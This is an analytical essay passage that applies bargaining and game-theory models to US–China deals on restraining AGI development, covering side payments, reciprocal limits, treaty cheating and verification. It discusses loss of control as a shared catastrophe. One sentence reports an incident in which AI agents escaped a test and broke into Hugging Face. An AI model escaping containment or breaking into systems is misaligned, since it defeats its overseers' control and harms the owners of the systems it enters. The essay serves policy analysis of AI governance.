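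The buyer in the example has reason to be more impatient than the seller. Suppose the agreement would last five years and, as long as AGI has not arrived, its chance of arriving is the same each year. The buyer's estimate of 0.6 then implies a chance of about 17% a year that AGI arrives during negotiations and makes the deal pointless. For the seller, the figure is about 1%. If each also discounts the future by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to AGI, the total discount rate is 22% for the buyer and 6% for the seller. Under Rubinstein's model, the seller would then get 22/28 of the surplus, and the price would be just under 30 points.

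A good alternative to the deal helps the buyer get a lower price. Coase's farmer would never pay the rancher more than $9 to give up his cattle, because he could build a fence for $9. Export controls on chips may give the United States a similar alternative. Suppose that controls would halve the buyer's expected loss from 36 points to 18, but cause it another 4 points of losses. It would then lose 22 points without a deal, so it would pay at most 22 for one. If the seller's minimum stayed at 6.5, the price that splits the gains equally would fall to 14.25.

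This assumes that the buyer can keep the controls in place during the talks. If it could impose them only after walking out, the threat to do so would keep the price below 22 but wouldn't change it, because the two states would have settled on 21.25 anyway. The seller can also try to make the buyer's alternatives worse. Coase notes that a rancher might profit by enlarging his herd before the talks so that he can collect more for reducing it.

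The seller also has to know what the buyer would pay. In *Six Habits of Merely Effective Negotiators*, a large company refuses to pay the asking price for a small technology firm. It is willing to pay that much, but it plans to buy other firms in the same field and doesn't want their owners to learn the price. The two sides solve the problem by announcing a modest initial price. A government that expected to buy restraint from several countries in turn would have the same reason to hide how much it paid the first.

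A seller that has to guess the buyer's maximum may ask too much. Suppose it thinks the maximum is equally likely to be 12 or 36 points, and it can make only one final offer. Asking for 12 guarantees a gain of 5.5. Asking for 36 gives it an even chance of gaining 29.5, or 14.75 on average, so it asks for 36. If the buyer's maximum is really 12, there is no deal, although both states would have gained from one at 10 points. A buyer whose maximum is 36 would like the seller to think it is 12, and such bluffing is one reason deals that would benefit both sides fail.

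American officials would struggle to pretend that they valued Chinese restraint at only a few points, because Chinese negotiators can read what Bessent and others have said about the consequences of losing the race. A buyer would find it harder to judge what the seller was giving up. Delaney points out that satellites can show how large a country's data centres are but not which algorithms run in them. A state with a weak programme might therefore be able to demand as much for its restraint as a state with a strong one.

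### Why the talks could last for years

Even if both states know that a good deal exists, they may argue for a long time over its terms. Political scientists had often argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to interact far into the future, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but adds that a long future also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will be bound by those terms for longer.

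His model has two states and two possible agreements. Each state prefers a different one, but both prefer either agreement to none. Each waits for the other to give way, and both bear the cost of having no agreement in the meantime. In the slowest case, the average delay is

*s* / (*r* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *s*)) years,

where *s* is the difference in yearly value between the better and the worse agreement, *r* is the yearly rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the yearly costs of having no agreement. Fearon takes an example in which *s* is 1, both costs are 5 and *r* is 10%. The average delay is then one year, and the states settle within a year about 63% of the time. If they discounted the future at only 5%, the average delay would be two years. If both costs were 1 rather than 5, it would be five years even at the original rate. States therefore hold out longest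 when the terms matter a lot, the agreement will last, and doing without one is bearable for now.

An AGI agreement might fit this description well. Its terms could decide who leads in what may be the most important technology of the century, and both countries can tolerate another month without one. Fearon thinks the early Cold War arms race was this kind of contest. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and concluded that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". He knew the United States was also paying for the arms race, but he expected the Soviets to give way first. An American government that expected its lead in computing power to grow could reason the same way and put off a deal for Chinese restraint, even though it valued that restraint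 highly.

A deadline can shorten such contests. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, they let similar deadlines pass because the authority could be extended. The arrival of AGI would be a deadline for both states, but only the state that values AGI more believes it is close. The other state can wait without much worry, and according to Fearon, the state that loses less from having no agreement tends to get the terms it wants.

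His prediction of long delays depends on there being only two possible agreements. If the states can propose any price in between and know each other's valuations, they settle at once in models like Rubinstein's. Delays can return when valuations are secret, because a state may have to wait to prove that it needs better terms. States can divide money more finely than most other things, so a simple purchase should be quicker to negotiate than a treaty on who may build what. The length of past arms control talks is therefore better evidence about reciprocal limits than about one-sided restraint.

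### Who ends up building AGI

If, as Coase argues, trade passes rights to whoever values them most, the right to build AGI will go to the state that wants AGI most. In the example, the high-valuing state pays its rival to stop and then carries on alone, so trade does not stop both countries.

Further trade would not change this. After selling its own restraint, the low-valuing state would still gain if the buyer stopped too. It would avoid an expected loss of 3 points from the buyer's development and 1.5 from the shared catastrophe, so it would offer up to 4.5 points. The buyer would lose 42 points from giving up its own development and 4 in ordinary benefits and fixed costs, but gain 18 from averting the catastrophe. It would therefore want at least 28 points to stop, which is 23.5 more than the low-valuing state would offer.

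The outcome would be the same if international law forbade each country to build AGI without the other's consent. The high-valuing state would pay up to 28 points for that consent and could buy it for a little over 4.5. The low-valuing state could not afford its rival's consent, for which the rival would want at least 36, so again only the high-valuing state would build. As with the farmer and the rancher, the law would change who pays but not the outcome.

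Some people might welcome this outcome, because a state with no rival close behind could spend more time on safety, and one country building carefully may be less dangerous than two racing. But the state could also build quickly to secure its lead, and it would have less reason to listen to anyone else.

The two states would both stop if they were more afraid of a shared catastrophe. Suppose each put *R* at 70 points rather than 30. The high-valuing state would then expect to gain 42 points from averting the catastrophe, so it would want only 4 points to stop. The low-valuing state would offer up to 6.5. They could agree on a price of 5, and neither would build. Mutual restraint becomes possible because both states fear the same catastrophe, and the difference in how much they want AGI makes it harder.

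Other countries would also suffer in a catastrophe, but the two states leave those losses out of their calculations. In principle, these countries could contribute the missing 23.5 points needed to pay the high-valuing state to stop. However, the Coase theorem assumes that bargaining is free and that wealth does not limit what anyone can offer, and neither would be true here. Many of the countries are poor, and Coase thought private bargains were unlikely to work for something like smoke, which affects a vast number of people. Each country would also benefit from the payment whether or not it had contributed, so each would have a reason to let the others pay.

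## Why a state indifferent to AGI gains little from reciprocal limits

A state that buys its rival's restraint remains free to build AGI itself. Most proposed AI treaties would instead bind both countries, so each would mainly receive the other's restraint. A government that doubts AGI will arrive soon would gain little from that restraint but would still have to admit inspectors.

### The condition for signing

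Suppose that without an agreement both states carry on with frontier development. If AGI proves possible, each expects to gain *V* from its own development, lose *D* from its rival's, and lose *R* from a shared catastrophe. If both sign, all three disappear, and each bears the burdens *a* and *f* instead. With no side payment, a state is better off signing only if

*p* × (*D* + *R* − *V*) ≥ *a* + *f*.

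The objection concerns a state whose *p* is so small that the left-hand side falls short of the burdens on the right.

For the low-valuing state in the running example, *D* + *R* − *V* is 60 + 30 − 50 = 40 points. At a *p* of 0.05, this is worth 2 points. The burdens are 4 points, so signing would leave the state 2 points worse off. It would sign only if it put the chance of AGI at 4/40 = 0.10 or more.

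| *p* | Losses avoided, *p*(*D* + *R*) | Prize given up, *pV* | Burdens, *a* + *f* | Net gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 | −3.6 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4 | −2 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 27 | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 54 | 30 | 4 | 20 |

A sceptical state gives up almost none of the expected prize by signing, but its low belief in AGI shrinks the benefit of signing in the same proportion. Only the burdens stay the same size, so they decide whether signing is worthwhile. If *f* were 5 rather than 1, the state would need a *p* of 0.20 to sign. If the limits also covered its robots and factory software, so that *a* was 20 and *f* was 1, it would need a *p* of more than 0.5.

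*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives some idea of what *f* might include. Aarne and Petrie propose fitting AI chips with a processor that can prove what the chip has been used for. For rivals to trust such chips, they suggest cameras in the chip factories, background checks on staff, and a representative of each major bloc on site at all times. They also expect national intelligence agencies to look for cheating. The equipment need not cost much. Plan A's verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first and then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan. Most of *f* is therefore likely to be lost secrecy and exposure to a rival.

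Governments have accepted such burdens when they were frightened enough. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Finke argues that strong beliefs about the danger led states to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, although states had never before voluntarily given an international body so much control. He expects states negotiating over AI to be similarly convinced of the danger, because otherwise they would probably not be negotiating. The objection concerns states that are not convinced, which this reasoning leaves out.

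A treaty might burden a sceptical state less if it were easy to leave. Finke expects governments to want an easy exit because their views of AI may change quickly, and recommends a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. But a rival that wants lasting restraint could then count on only four months of it at a time.

### The objection in the debate over Plan A

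In July 2026 a critic on the forum LessWrong made this objection to Plan A in a post titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in many other industries, from batteries to industrial robots. The critic argues that it is unclear whether the American lead will grow, whether eight months would be enough for dominance, and whether Beijing would see it coming. A rising and confident country may see no need for one of the most invasive deals in history.

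One of Plan A's authors replied that if China catches up, or does not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this "significantly undermines our argument" for why China would want a deal. The author added that the United States would then be more likely to want one, because the side falling behind generally has more reason to deal. The critic accepted this.

The added point holds in only one of the two cases. If China really catches up, the United States is less likely to win and has more to fear from losing, so its *V* falls and its *D* rises. If China is still behind and merely fails to see why that matters, China loses its interest in a deal, while the United States keeps its lead and has no new reason to sign.

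Later in the exchange, the critic points out that Plan A would let each country disable much of the other's newer computing power. The critic calls this danger "concrete and definite", whereas the danger of an AI takeover looks diffuse and uncertain to a senior official. An official who thinks this way multiplies the treaty's benefits by a small *p* but counts its burdens in full, which helps explain why the burdens weigh so heavily.

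In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. As long as both are true, he says, they are "probably not going to want to make a deal".

The same reasoning applies to any government that regards AI as an ordinary technology. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who dismiss superintelligence see an ordinary technological race that does not warrant international coordination on the scale of efforts against nuclear proliferation. The paper quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that the lack of a shared understanding of the stakes is likely to undermine "stable international agreements". His warning is compatible with his optimism about cooperation with China if he has in mind something less demanding than a mutual halt.

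### How far a small payment goes

A good reply to the objection is that a state that barely loses by signing needs little compensation to agree. In the example, the low-valuing state needs only 2 points. The high-valuing state gains 0.6 × (60 + 30 − 70) − 4 = 8 points from reciprocal limits, so any transfer between 2 and 8 points leaves both better off. If they split the surplus equally, the transfer is 5 points and each gains 3.

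This deal would still be possible with a government that was certain AGI would not arrive. That government would lose 4 points by signing, the whole of *a* + *f*, but its rival could still compensate it for that loss. The high-valuing state could also offer less intrusive inspections or narrower limits instead of money. If the low-valuing state's burdens fell from 4 points to 2, it would no longer need a payment.

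However, the rival has to offer something that a sceptic wants. Kokotajlo describes the "horse trading" that might precede an agreement. Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms by making AI research public, which he calls a serious concession to China, and would get a lasting advantage in computing power in return. A government that doubts AGI would value the published research mainly for its help with ordinary AI products. Any further value would depend on AGI, so the government would multiply it by the same small *p* that it applies to its rival's restraint. Market access, or chips for uses that the treaty allows, would be worth the same to the government whatever it thought of AGI.

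Reciprocal limits also leave little room for the burdens to grow. If *a* + *f* rose above 7 points for each state, the high-valuing state would gain less than 5 and the low-valuing state would lose more than 5, so no payment could make both better off. A one-sided purchase would still be possible even if the seller's burdens rose to more than 30 points.

A more basic limit comes from the high-valuing state's own ambitions. Suppose its *V* were 120 rather than 70, because it was confident of winning and expected enormous benefits. Signing would then cost it 22 points before it paid anyone anything:

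0.6 × (60 + 30 − 120) − 4 = −22.

The low-valuing state would still lose 2. Neither state would have a gain to share with the other, so no payment between them could make the deal worthwhile for both. The paid deal already fails once *V* passes 80, because the high-valuing state then gains less than the 2 points needed to compensate its rival.

Whether it helps for one state to care more about AGI therefore depends on what it cares about. If the high-valuing state's *D* rose from 60 to 100, its gain from reciprocal limits would rise from 8 points to 32, and it could offer large concessions for a treaty. A rise in *V* would reduce its gain. Aarne and Petrie suggest that when a leading state is uninterested in a treaty, the state behind it could offer concessions. That may work when the follower is frightened, but the low-valuing state in the example would have nothing to offer.

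### Why one-sided restraint produces a larger surplus

Raising the high-valuing state's *V* to 120 would not affect a one-sided purchase, because the buyer keeps its own programme. The two kinds of deal produce very different surpluses even with the original numbers. The table first shows the low-valuing state stopping alone, then adds its rival's restraint. All figures exclude side payments.

| Step | Low-valuing state | High-valuing state | Both together |
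|---|---|---|---|
| The low-valuing state stops | −6.5 | +36 | +29.5 |
| The high-valuing state stops as well | +4.5 | −28 | −23.5 |
| Result: reciprocal limits | −2 | +8 | +6 |

Adding the high-valuing state's restraint cuts the joint surplus from 29.5 points to 6. It would raise the surplus only if that state feared catastrophe much more. Just to make up the 23.5 points, its *R* would have to rise by 23.5/0.6, or about 39 points, to about 69, almost as much as the 70 it hopes to gain. The difference in valuations gives only the low-valuing state a reason to sell its restraint.

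Reciprocal limits produce more surplus when the two states value AGI more similarly. If the low-valuing state came to share its rival's estimate of 0.6, it would gain 20 points from reciprocal limits instead of losing 2, and the total surplus would rise from 6 points to 28. The surplus from a one-sided purchase would fall from 29.5 points to 2, because the seller would want much more for its restraint. Someone who wants both countries to stop should therefore hope that Beijing and Washington come to agree about AGI, even though their disagreement makes it cheaper to buy one country's restraint.

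These figures assume that the shared danger is as great when one state builds alone as when both do. That may be too pessimistic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that a two-year lead would leave time for safety work and a two-month lead would leave none. If stopping one state halved the expected harm from catastrophe, the surplus from the one-sided deal would rise by about 10 points to about 39, while the surplus from reciprocal limits would still be 6. The comparison would shift toward reciprocal limits only if the danger were greater when one state builds alone, for example because a state without rivals grew careless.

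### When both governments believe in AGI

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that persuading a skeptical government that AGI is coming would not secure reciprocal limits either, and he called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". In his view, governments that took the dangers seriously would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake, and that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would therefore be tempted to break an agreement and would fear that the other was about to do so.

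He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could overwhelm the other by secretly building more. If both had disarmed completely, a secret programme could have given one of them a decisive advantage. He thinks an agreement on AI would resemble complete disarmament, because a few months of cheating might decide who wins.

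Signing and complying are different decisions, and Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about the second. A state might prefer a mutual halt to a race and still prefer to cheat while its rival holds back. Aarne and Petrie give a condition for when cheating does not pay. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, with a value of 0. A state then has no reason to cheat if

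*U* × (1 − *P*) × *q* < 1,

where *U* is the value of winning the race safely, *P* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. They suggest a *U* of 1.5 and a *P* of 0.1, in which case cheating pays only if *q* is above 0.74. They doubt that it would be, because a rival that quickly detected the cheating could rejoin the race almost level.

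Their answer depends heavily on how much states want to win. If *U* is 3 rather than 1.5, a state gains by cheating whenever *q* is above 0.37, so even an equal chance of winning would tempt it to cheat. Aschenbrenner's "decisive advantage" suggests a high *U*, and his claim that breakout is easy amounts to a high *q*. They disagree with him more about these numbers than about the logic.

The same formula applies to a state deciding whether to join, but a state already in the lead starts with a higher *q*. Aarne and Petrie think that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join. At a *U* of 1.5, it would do so only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, rather than the 10% in their example. Kokotajlo guesses that the United States is less likely than China to end up wanting a deal. He thinks Americans are more likely to take loss of control seriously, but their lead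 may persuade them that they can safely keep going.

Aarne and Petrie leave out the sceptical state. If the risk appears very low, they write, a serious attempt at coordination is "unlikely to materialize". Their formula omits the chance that AGI never arrives and the burdens of inspection. In their model, a state that cared little about winning would therefore always keep the agreement, provided it saw some risk of catastrophe. But that state would still greatly fear losing, unlike a government that thinks AGI is far off.

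Aschenbrenner favours a deal, but only once it is clear that the United States will decisively win. Washington would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for non-proliferation and safety rules. By then, China's *V* would have fallen close to zero and its *D* would be very large. The deal would compensate the losing side for its restraint rather than require both sides to halt.

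### Whether a middle level of belief would work

A government might think AGI likely enough to sign, but not likely enough to make cheating worthwhile. Suppose a signatory that secretly resumed work would expect to gain 70 points if AGI proved possible, after allowing for the added danger of catastrophe and the chance that its rival caught up. Suppose it would also expect to lose 14 points to trade sanctions, given its chance of getting caught. Cheating would then be worthwhile at any *p* above 14/70 = 0.20. The low-valuing state signs if its *p* is at least 0.10, so it would both sign and comply if its *p* were between 0.10 and 0.20.

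Stricter inspection would move both ends of this range. If it caught more cheats and raised the expected loss from sanctions to 35 points, a state would gain from cheating only above 0.50. But if it also raised *f* from 1 to 5, the low-valuing state would not sign below 0.20, and the high-valuing state, which has a larger prize to give up, would not sign below 0.40. For the treaty to hold, the high-valuing state's estimate would have to stay between 0.40 and 0.50 and its rival's between 0.20 and 0.50. A single breakthrough could push either estimate out of its range.

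*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer some support for a middle range. In its model, two states each either race towards superintelligence or pause. Certainty about whether superintelligence can be built encourages racing, whereas moderate uncertainty makes a pause more attractive. By the paper's formulas, if two equally capable states are fairly certain and the winner takes everything, each will keep to a mutual pause only if a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. With twice as much uncertainty, the threshold falls to about 0.76 times.

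However, the uncertainty in their formulas is about who wins. More uncertainty makes a lead in capability improve a state's chances less, but one of the two states always wins. A government could be sure that superintelligence was coming and very unsure who would build it first. The model shows that this doubt discourages racing, but it does not represent a government that doubts whether AGI will arrive at all. Roussel and colleagues also leave for future work the case where the two states hold different beliefs about the danger.

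A more promising solution is for both governments to become much more afraid of catastrophe. If the high-valuing state's *R* rises from 30 to 90 while its *p* stays at 0.6, its gain from reciprocal limits rises from 8 points to 44. Its expected gain from cheating falls from 70 points to 10, because cheating would bring the whole danger back. Even if AGI is certain, that gain is smaller than the original 14-point loss from sanctions. Aarne and Petrie's formula gives a similar result. If the chance of catastrophe is greater than 1 − 1/*U*, cheating leaves a state worse off however likely it is to win. When *U* is 1.5, that threshold is one in three. They admit that this result is too strong, because a state far enough ahead could give up some of its lead to make its AI safer, and might then find cheating attractive again.

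The answer to Aschenbrenner can hold even if governments are fully convinced, but only if they believe that whoever won in secret would probably lose control of what they had built. He expects fear of AI and desire for dominance to grow together. If they do, the outcome depends on which grows faster.

Kokotajlo describes two ways in which Chinese leaders might come to want a deal, and they would affect compliance differently. Incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, might convince them that loss of control is a real danger. That would raise *R* and make both signing and complying more attractive. Alternatively, they might conclude that superintelligence is only a few years away and that American computing power will keep them behind. That would raise *p* and *D* and lower *V*, giving them a strong reason to sign but also a strong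 reason to cheat, because a secret programme might be their only chance of catching up.

Either change could also come too late. Kokotajlo says his team has run about 100 war games on AI, and that in many of them the United States and China agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue or something similar had happened. War games are weak evidence of what real governments would do, but these suggest that leaders could go quickly from seeing no need for a treaty to desperately wanting one.

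## What game-theoretic models of the AGI race show when payoffs are unequal

The running example assumes that both states would continue frontier development without an agreement. But a state that cared little about AGI might hold back anyway, and its rival would then have no reason to offer anything for its restraint. Game theory helps to check this assumption because it is a method for working out each state's best choice given what the other is likely to do.

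### RAND's model of the race

In the model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a "baseline" pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country then builds AGI first and receives a payoff *A*. The other receives a smaller payoff *B* from adopting what the winner built.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is *x*, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country lowers each country's payoff by *c*, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

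Suppose a country expects its rival to keep to the baseline pace. If it does the same, its expected payoff is 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, it expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Accelerating is therefore worthwhile only if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is the improvement in the country's odds multiplied by the difference between winning and losing.

A country that expects its rival to accelerate always does better by accelerating too. Both countries would then lose *c* whatever it did, but accelerating raises its own chance of being first from *x* to a half.

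If the left-hand side of the test is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, it is a coordination game, in which each country holds back as long as it expects the other to. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and the countries must trust each other enough to reach mutual restraint, the better outcome.

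In Abraham and colleagues' model, someone always builds AGI, so restraint means a slower and safer race, not a halt. The model includes no cost for inspectors. Both countries also have the same payoffs and the same view of the danger, and Abraham and colleagues leave unequal payoffs and differing perceptions to future work.

### The same model with unequal states

Their formulas are easy to extend to states with unequal payoffs, though the extension below is not theirs and its numbers are only illustrative. In this example, *x* is 0.3, so accelerating against a cautious rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. For the high-valuing state, the difference between winning and losing, *A* − *B*, is 100 points and *c* is 12. For the low-valuing state, *A* − *B* is 10 and *c* is 7.

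The better odds are worth 20 points to the high-valuing state, more than the 12 it would lose, but only 2 points to the low-valuing state, which would lose 7. The table gives the payoffs for each outcome relative to mutual restraint, with the high-valuing state's payoff first.

| | Low-valuing state holds back | Low-valuing state accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| High-valuing state holds back | 0, 0 | −32, −5 |
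| High-valuing state accelerates | +8, −9 | −12, −7 |

The high-valuing state accelerates no matter what its rival does. The low-valuing state would hold back if its rival did, but its rival won't, so it also accelerates and loses 7 points instead of the 9 it would lose by holding back alone. Mutual restraint would leave the high-valuing state 12 points better off and the low-valuing state 7 points better off.

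An outside observer who saw two states racing might conclude that they valued AGI equally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story that it is already racing becomes widely accepted. The difference in how much the two states valued AGI would show only under an agreement. If the other state complied, the state that valued AGI less would lose 5 points by cheating, while the state that valued it more would gain 8, so inspectors would mostly need to watch the state that valued it more.

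Reciprocal limits look better here than in the running example. If only the low-valuing state holds back, it does 2 points worse than in the race and its rival does 20 points better, for a surplus of 18. If both hold back, the surplus is 19. In the running example, adding the high-valuing state's restraint cut the surplus from 29.5 points to 6, because a halt takes the prize away from that state. A slower race leaves it the same even chance of winning, so a state that would refuse a mutual halt might accept a mutual slowdown.

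### Indifference to the prize and disbelief in the danger

In this game, each state's gain from mutual restraint equals its *c*, because its odds of winning are even whether both states race or neither does. If the low-valuing state stopped caring who won, so that *A* equalled *B*, it would still gain 7 points from a mutual slowdown. If it instead stopped believing in the danger, its *c* would fall to zero, so it would gain nothing from a slowdown and would accelerate for even a slight advantage. A state that does not care who wins therefore still has a reason to accept reciprocal limits, as long as it believes in the danger.

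The model assumes that AGI is certain and inspection is free, so it leaves out a government that thinks AGI is unlikely. At the running example's probability of 0.05, the low-valuing state's expected gain would fall from 7 points to 0.35, less than even 1 point of inspection costs.

The result also depends on restraint not changing each state's odds of winning. Suppose the high-valuing state had a 60% chance of winning an all-out race but only a 50% chance in a slower one. It would then lose 10 of the 12 points it stood to gain from a slowdown. If its chance in the all-out race were above 62%, it would be better off racing. A leading state that expects a slowdown to erode its lead may therefore refuse one even if it takes the danger seriously.

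Abraham and colleagues treat *c* as independent of the prize but acknowledge that the two could be linked. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) links them completely. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what that research can make safe, it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits and does them no other harm. A firm that expects small profits therefore has little to gain by avoiding disaster.

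RAND's assumption fits governments better than Fudenberg and Koh's, at least when the danger is loss of control, because a government stands to lose its citizens and its existing economy in a disaster, whatever it hopes to gain from AGI. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though they note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they took wider losses into account.

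*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", which measures how much the state minds its rival's strength. The paper concludes that any positive coefficient pushes states to race and to cut safety to a minimum. But if both states gave up one unit of capability, a state with a coefficient of 3 would gain 2 points of security, while one with a coefficient of 0.2 would lose 0.8. By this formula alone, a state that barely minds its rival's strength would slow down only if its rival compensated it with at least 0.8 points. This is the objection to reciprocal limits, and it holds here because the formula leaves out the danger both states share. If the state also expected a mutual slowdown to reduce its losses from catastrophe by 1 point, it would agree without compensation.

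### Whether an indifferent state would answer cheating

The high-valuing state gains 8 points by cheating on a mutual slowdown if its rival does not respond. Abraham and colleagues examine a possible response in a repeated version of their game, in which the states choose again each round and AGI may arrive in any round. Both states hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate in every later round.

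A cheater then has better odds only in the round before its rival responds, but it still exposes itself to the danger. If ordinary returns from AI are the same at either pace, the high-valuing state gains by cheating only if AGI has more than a 12/20, or 60%, chance of arriving in that one round. With rounds of a few months, the threat of retaliation should be more than enough to deter cheating.

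However, its rival has to be willing to carry out the threat. The low-valuing state gains only 2 points by going back to racing. If it had to spend more than that on chips and researchers, it would do better to leave the cheating unanswered. A state for which *A* equals *B* gains nothing by resuming, and a rival that knows this can cheat safely. The problem does not come up in RAND's version, where both countries have the same reason to race.

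The low-valuing state could retaliate in other ways. Any penalty worth more than 8 points would deter its rival, and trade sanctions might be enough. It could also sabotage its rival's AGI project, even if it doesn't want AGI itself. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. In a single round, both choose sabotage, although they would grow faster by cooperating. Adding repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes existential risks that build up over time. Sabotage could therefore make an indifferent state's threats believable, but it could also start the conflict that the agreement was meant to prevent.

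### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

The two countries in RAND's model are equally capable. Roussel and colleagues put one country ahead of the other and find four possible "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, the danger is so great that both countries pause. In Preemption, they fear each other more than catastrophe, so both race. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, as in RAND's coordination game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

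The paper's formulas show how Subversion can arise. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states behaved alike, and a safe win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a catastrophe −2. If the leader pauses and there is little uncertainty about how much capability the technology requires, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to about 33% by racing. This raises its expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.18, even with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. When the laggard races, the leader expects 0.57 if it pauses and 0.47 if it races too. It pauses because it would probably win anyway, and a win after a pause is safe.

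In this case, a race is less likely if the laggard cares less about winning. Roussel and colleagues measure the harm from catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, and they use the same ratio for both states. If the laggard valued a safe win half as much but feared catastrophe just as much, its ratio would be four instead of two. By their formulas, it races only if the ratio is below about 3.7, so it would now pause without a treaty. But if it did not believe in the danger at all, it would race even if it valued winning only a little.

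Roussel and colleagues assume the 15% risk, based on surveys of AI researchers. States lose very little by pausing in this model, because one of them still wins the whole prize when both pause. The finding that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest therefore applies more easily to a delay than to a permanent ban.

Fudenberg and Koh also describe an equilibrium in which the leader pauses and the follower races, but in their model the follower's racing does no harm. The danger depends only on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research, so the follower doesn't add to it before catching up. Once it has caught up, the firms can pause together. If disaster is unlikely, both firms race, and at intermediate levels of danger either pattern is stable. Pauses are harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival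 notices.

A racing laggard may not be harmless if it skips safety work to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that equally capable systems are equally dangerous, but such a laggard's system would probably be more dangerous than the leader's was at the same level of capability. Subversion therefore seems the more realistic description of a state that is rushing.

### Whether shared danger can restrain a race under way

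*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that making a shared catastrophe worse does not slow a race. Suppose a country that deploys AGI loses 10 points, and the deployment has an even chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, both countries lose 100 points. If it is safe, the country that deployed first takes the whole prize.

Tan compares a country's payoff from deploying first with its payoff from letting its rival do so. The country expects to lose 50 points from catastrophe either way, so this loss doesn't affect the choice. By deploying first, it gains half the value of the prize, on average, and loses 10 points. It therefore deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 20. But the prize must be worth more than 120 for the country to be better off than if nobody deployed, because the gain must then also make up for the expected loss from catastrophe.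 Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because a country in it expects to end up worse off and deploys anyway. If the catastrophe took away 200 points rather than 100, the region would run from 20 to 220.

Tan concludes that voluntary pause agreements are "unlikely to be effective" because they leave these payoffs unchanged. The expected loss also cancels out in RAND's model once a country expects its rival to accelerate. As Tan explains, the countries in RAND's model are deciding whether to start racing, whereas those in Tan's are already racing and expect each other to continue. Tan therefore assumes that waiting means letting the rival deploy. If both countries could rely on a pause, waiting would avoid the danger, and the expected loss would no longer cancel out. The argument is a good reason to doubt a pause that neither country can check or enforce, but it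 does not show that an enforceable one would fail.

Tan accepts that a leader could weigh the danger properly if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from being able to deploy. But monitoring would also reveal when somebody was close, which might set off a last-minute sprint.

A rival that could deploy but did not want to would have a similar calming effect. Tan gives both countries the same prize, but suppose it were worth only 15 points to the state that values it less. That state would not deploy first, because 15 is less than 20. If its rival knew this, the rival would have nobody to beat and could wait until the prize justified the danger.

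The low-valuing state might still deploy first if it trusted its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. By going first, it avoids an additional 5 points of expected catastrophe. Tan calls this a "saviour premium". Here it lowers the state's threshold from 20 points to 10, so a prize of 15 is enough.

Tan proposes closing the suicide region by having whoever deploys first post a large financial guarantee or share the prize with the loser. Kapelko (2026) objects in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that this requires an authority able to coerce the players, and that no such authority exists over states. Two governments could still write prize-sharing into a treaty, but each would have to trust the other to honor it after winning.

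### How much both states would pay for monitoring

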